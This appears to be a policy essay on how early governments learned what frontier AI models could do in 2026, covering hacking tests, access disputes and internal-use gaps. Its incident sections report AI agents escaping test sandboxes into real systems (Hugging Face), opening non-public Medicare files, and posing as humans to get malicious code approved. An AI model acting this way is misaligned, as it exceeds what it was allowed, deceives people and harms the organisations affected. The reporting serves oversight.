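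AISI found a smaller gap in a simulated attack on a company network. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos could not complete another of AISI's simulations, an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

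Some organisations outside government also had early access, however. METR had an early version in March. On launch day, 11 other companies and organisations joined Anthropic as partners in its programme for securing important software, and more than 40 others also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The partners included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Many cabinet departments waited longer for access than the partners did.

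### How prepared officials were

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called a meeting on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*. The meetings that week included emergency talks with banking executives. Bessent had held his call with the technology companies some days earlier, so he, at least, already knew about the danger.

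The government knew about the model but was not ready for it. The Treasury was still trying to get access so it could look for flaws in its own software. In its e-mail of 14 April, the budget office did not promise departments the model and said only that more information would come in the following weeks. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain or use the model.

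The national security agencies don't seem to have had a plan either. Nextgov/FCW's sources described NSA analysts "casually chatting" about the model after its release. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the model had left defence officials profoundly uncertain about how to judge cyber risk. Both accounts are anonymous, and an agency with a secret plan would not advertise it. Still, nobody has described an agency that had prepared for a model like this.

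Some of the confusion came from a dispute between the government and Anthropic, not from a lack of foresight. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and the White House told agencies to phase out its products, but a court blocked the ban in March. Officials who wanted Mythos in April were asking for a product from a company their own government had just tried to stop using, and they might have been just as slow if they had known about the model for a year.

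The government learned how Mythos performed against classified systems, which outsiders could not have discovered. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Later that month a US official confirmed a weaker claim, that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a government test, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Only people with clearances could run that test, so for some time they knew more than anyone outside about what the model could do to well-guarded networks. But Anthropic, which built the model, had already warned them that it was dangerous.

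That secret knowledge may also explain why the administration restricted Anthropic's next models. In June the company released Mythos 5 to a small group and a more limited version, Fable 5, to the public. The administration then ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, but said that the government's concern about a possible security issue did not justify this. More than 100 security experts and executives, many of whom had experience with rival models, wrote to the government to object, saying that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The public record doesn't show whether the officials knew something that the experts didn't or had less experience of the alternatives.

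The British government published an open letter urging businesses to rehearse their response to a serious attack, and PoliticsHome reported that the security industry had received it well. Other countries depended on Britain for information. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many governments were extremely interested in learning from AISI's work on Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

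### Access that others can withdraw

Five months later Britain nearly lost its own early access, though it still had it at the start of September. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson did not say when the tests began, and it is also unclear when CAISI first had the model. By 3 September the public had known for four weeks that Astra might have worrying hacking abilities, so the testers' advantage was that they could measure those abilities.

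Meanwhile, Anthropic had released a frontier model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as a minister told the House of Lords in June (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). ITPro reported that the Mythos 5.1 release was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. AISI later explained that nobody outside the United States had the new model, so American companies could use it while the British government's specialists could not examine it.

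Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had held back a second model by 25 September and that OpenAI was expected to do the same. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. Its sources were anonymous, but one was a senior administration official.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He had good reason to be careful, because AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over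 a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The episode is evidence against the idea that governments in general learn of advances first. Britain probably had the most experienced government testers in the world, yet for several weeks they knew less about the newest models than Anthropic's American customers did.

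### Accidents that governments heard about late

Officials can have early access to a model without knowing what it is doing elsewhere. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision, opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out 84 days later, on 10 September, and the public found out about two weeks after that. OpenAI may not have noticed the incident immediately, so the 84-day delay doesn't show how long the company kept the matter to itself.

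Narayan mentioned the Australian case in his October speech. He said the British government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them and help the people affected, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

The best-known incident of the year began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Unless an intelligence agency had traced the attack independently, US officials could not have known of OpenAI's role before then. It is unclear when OpenAI told them, but the attack itself had been public for four days by 20 July.

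British politicians were still seeking information about the July incident in September. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) asking for an update on several AI issues, beginning with the escape, which it described as "widely reported".

Companies can also be slow to learn what their own models have done. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which a model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments. The incidents went back to April, so even a government that knew everything Anthropic's managers knew in May would have missed them.

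In one case officials did find out first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In the worst case an agent had invented online identities to pass as a human and get someone to approve malicious code. The agents ran on versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the public could not use, so no outsider could have discovered this.

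AISI published its findings about a week later. A government had produced this new knowledge itself, but only because two companies had given it access to their models. The findings were an observation rather than a forecast, since AISI would presumably not have given the agents open internet access if it had expected them to behave this way. By then, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders knew that agents could cause real harm during a test.

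### Models that stay inside companies

Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks such gaps are growing. In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, it said that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release (AI Security Institute, 2026). Some may never go on sale. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning what AI can do only after a considerable delay.

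AISI is worried mainly because companies use these models to build the next ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the models inside the companies could pull further ahead of those that outsiders can test. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The agents' work is not necessarily as valuable as a person's. AISI acknowledged that much of the data came from the companies' own estimates, and said that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

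Some of the evidence was already public when the prime minister received the letter. Anthropic had published its 26% figure on 17 September, more than ten weeks earlier. AISI may have added details that companies shared in confidence, and its judgement deserves more weight than a newspaper's because its staff test the models. But an informed outsider could have told Burnham in September that AI research was rapidly becoming more automated.

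Officials have few ways to check what a company is doing internally. In the United States, the duty to report large training runs to the Commerce Department ended in January 2025, along with the Biden executive order that created it. The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 order cover models that a company is about to release. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so officials there may know something that outsiders don't. However, the companies write the summaries, and the state emergency planners who receive them are not the officials people usually suspect of having secret knowledge about AI.

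The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants better evidence, and its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, published with the letter, discusses what information would help governments and the public keep track. Voluntary standards on monitoring and openness were also planned. In the autumn OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, according to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter. Such evaluators could see an unreleased model at work, as long as the company kept letting them in.

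Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he quoted AISI's conclusion that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though AISI called this highly uncertain. He also found it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since he took office in July.

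10 Downing Street went further in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which said that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That isn't true of everyone, since *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, had described very rapid progress, but it is probably true of the prime minister's own advisers. Burnham wanted developers to be open about what they knew and quick to report incidents. He had spent part of the previous weekend phoning Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to ask what they were seeing in their research.
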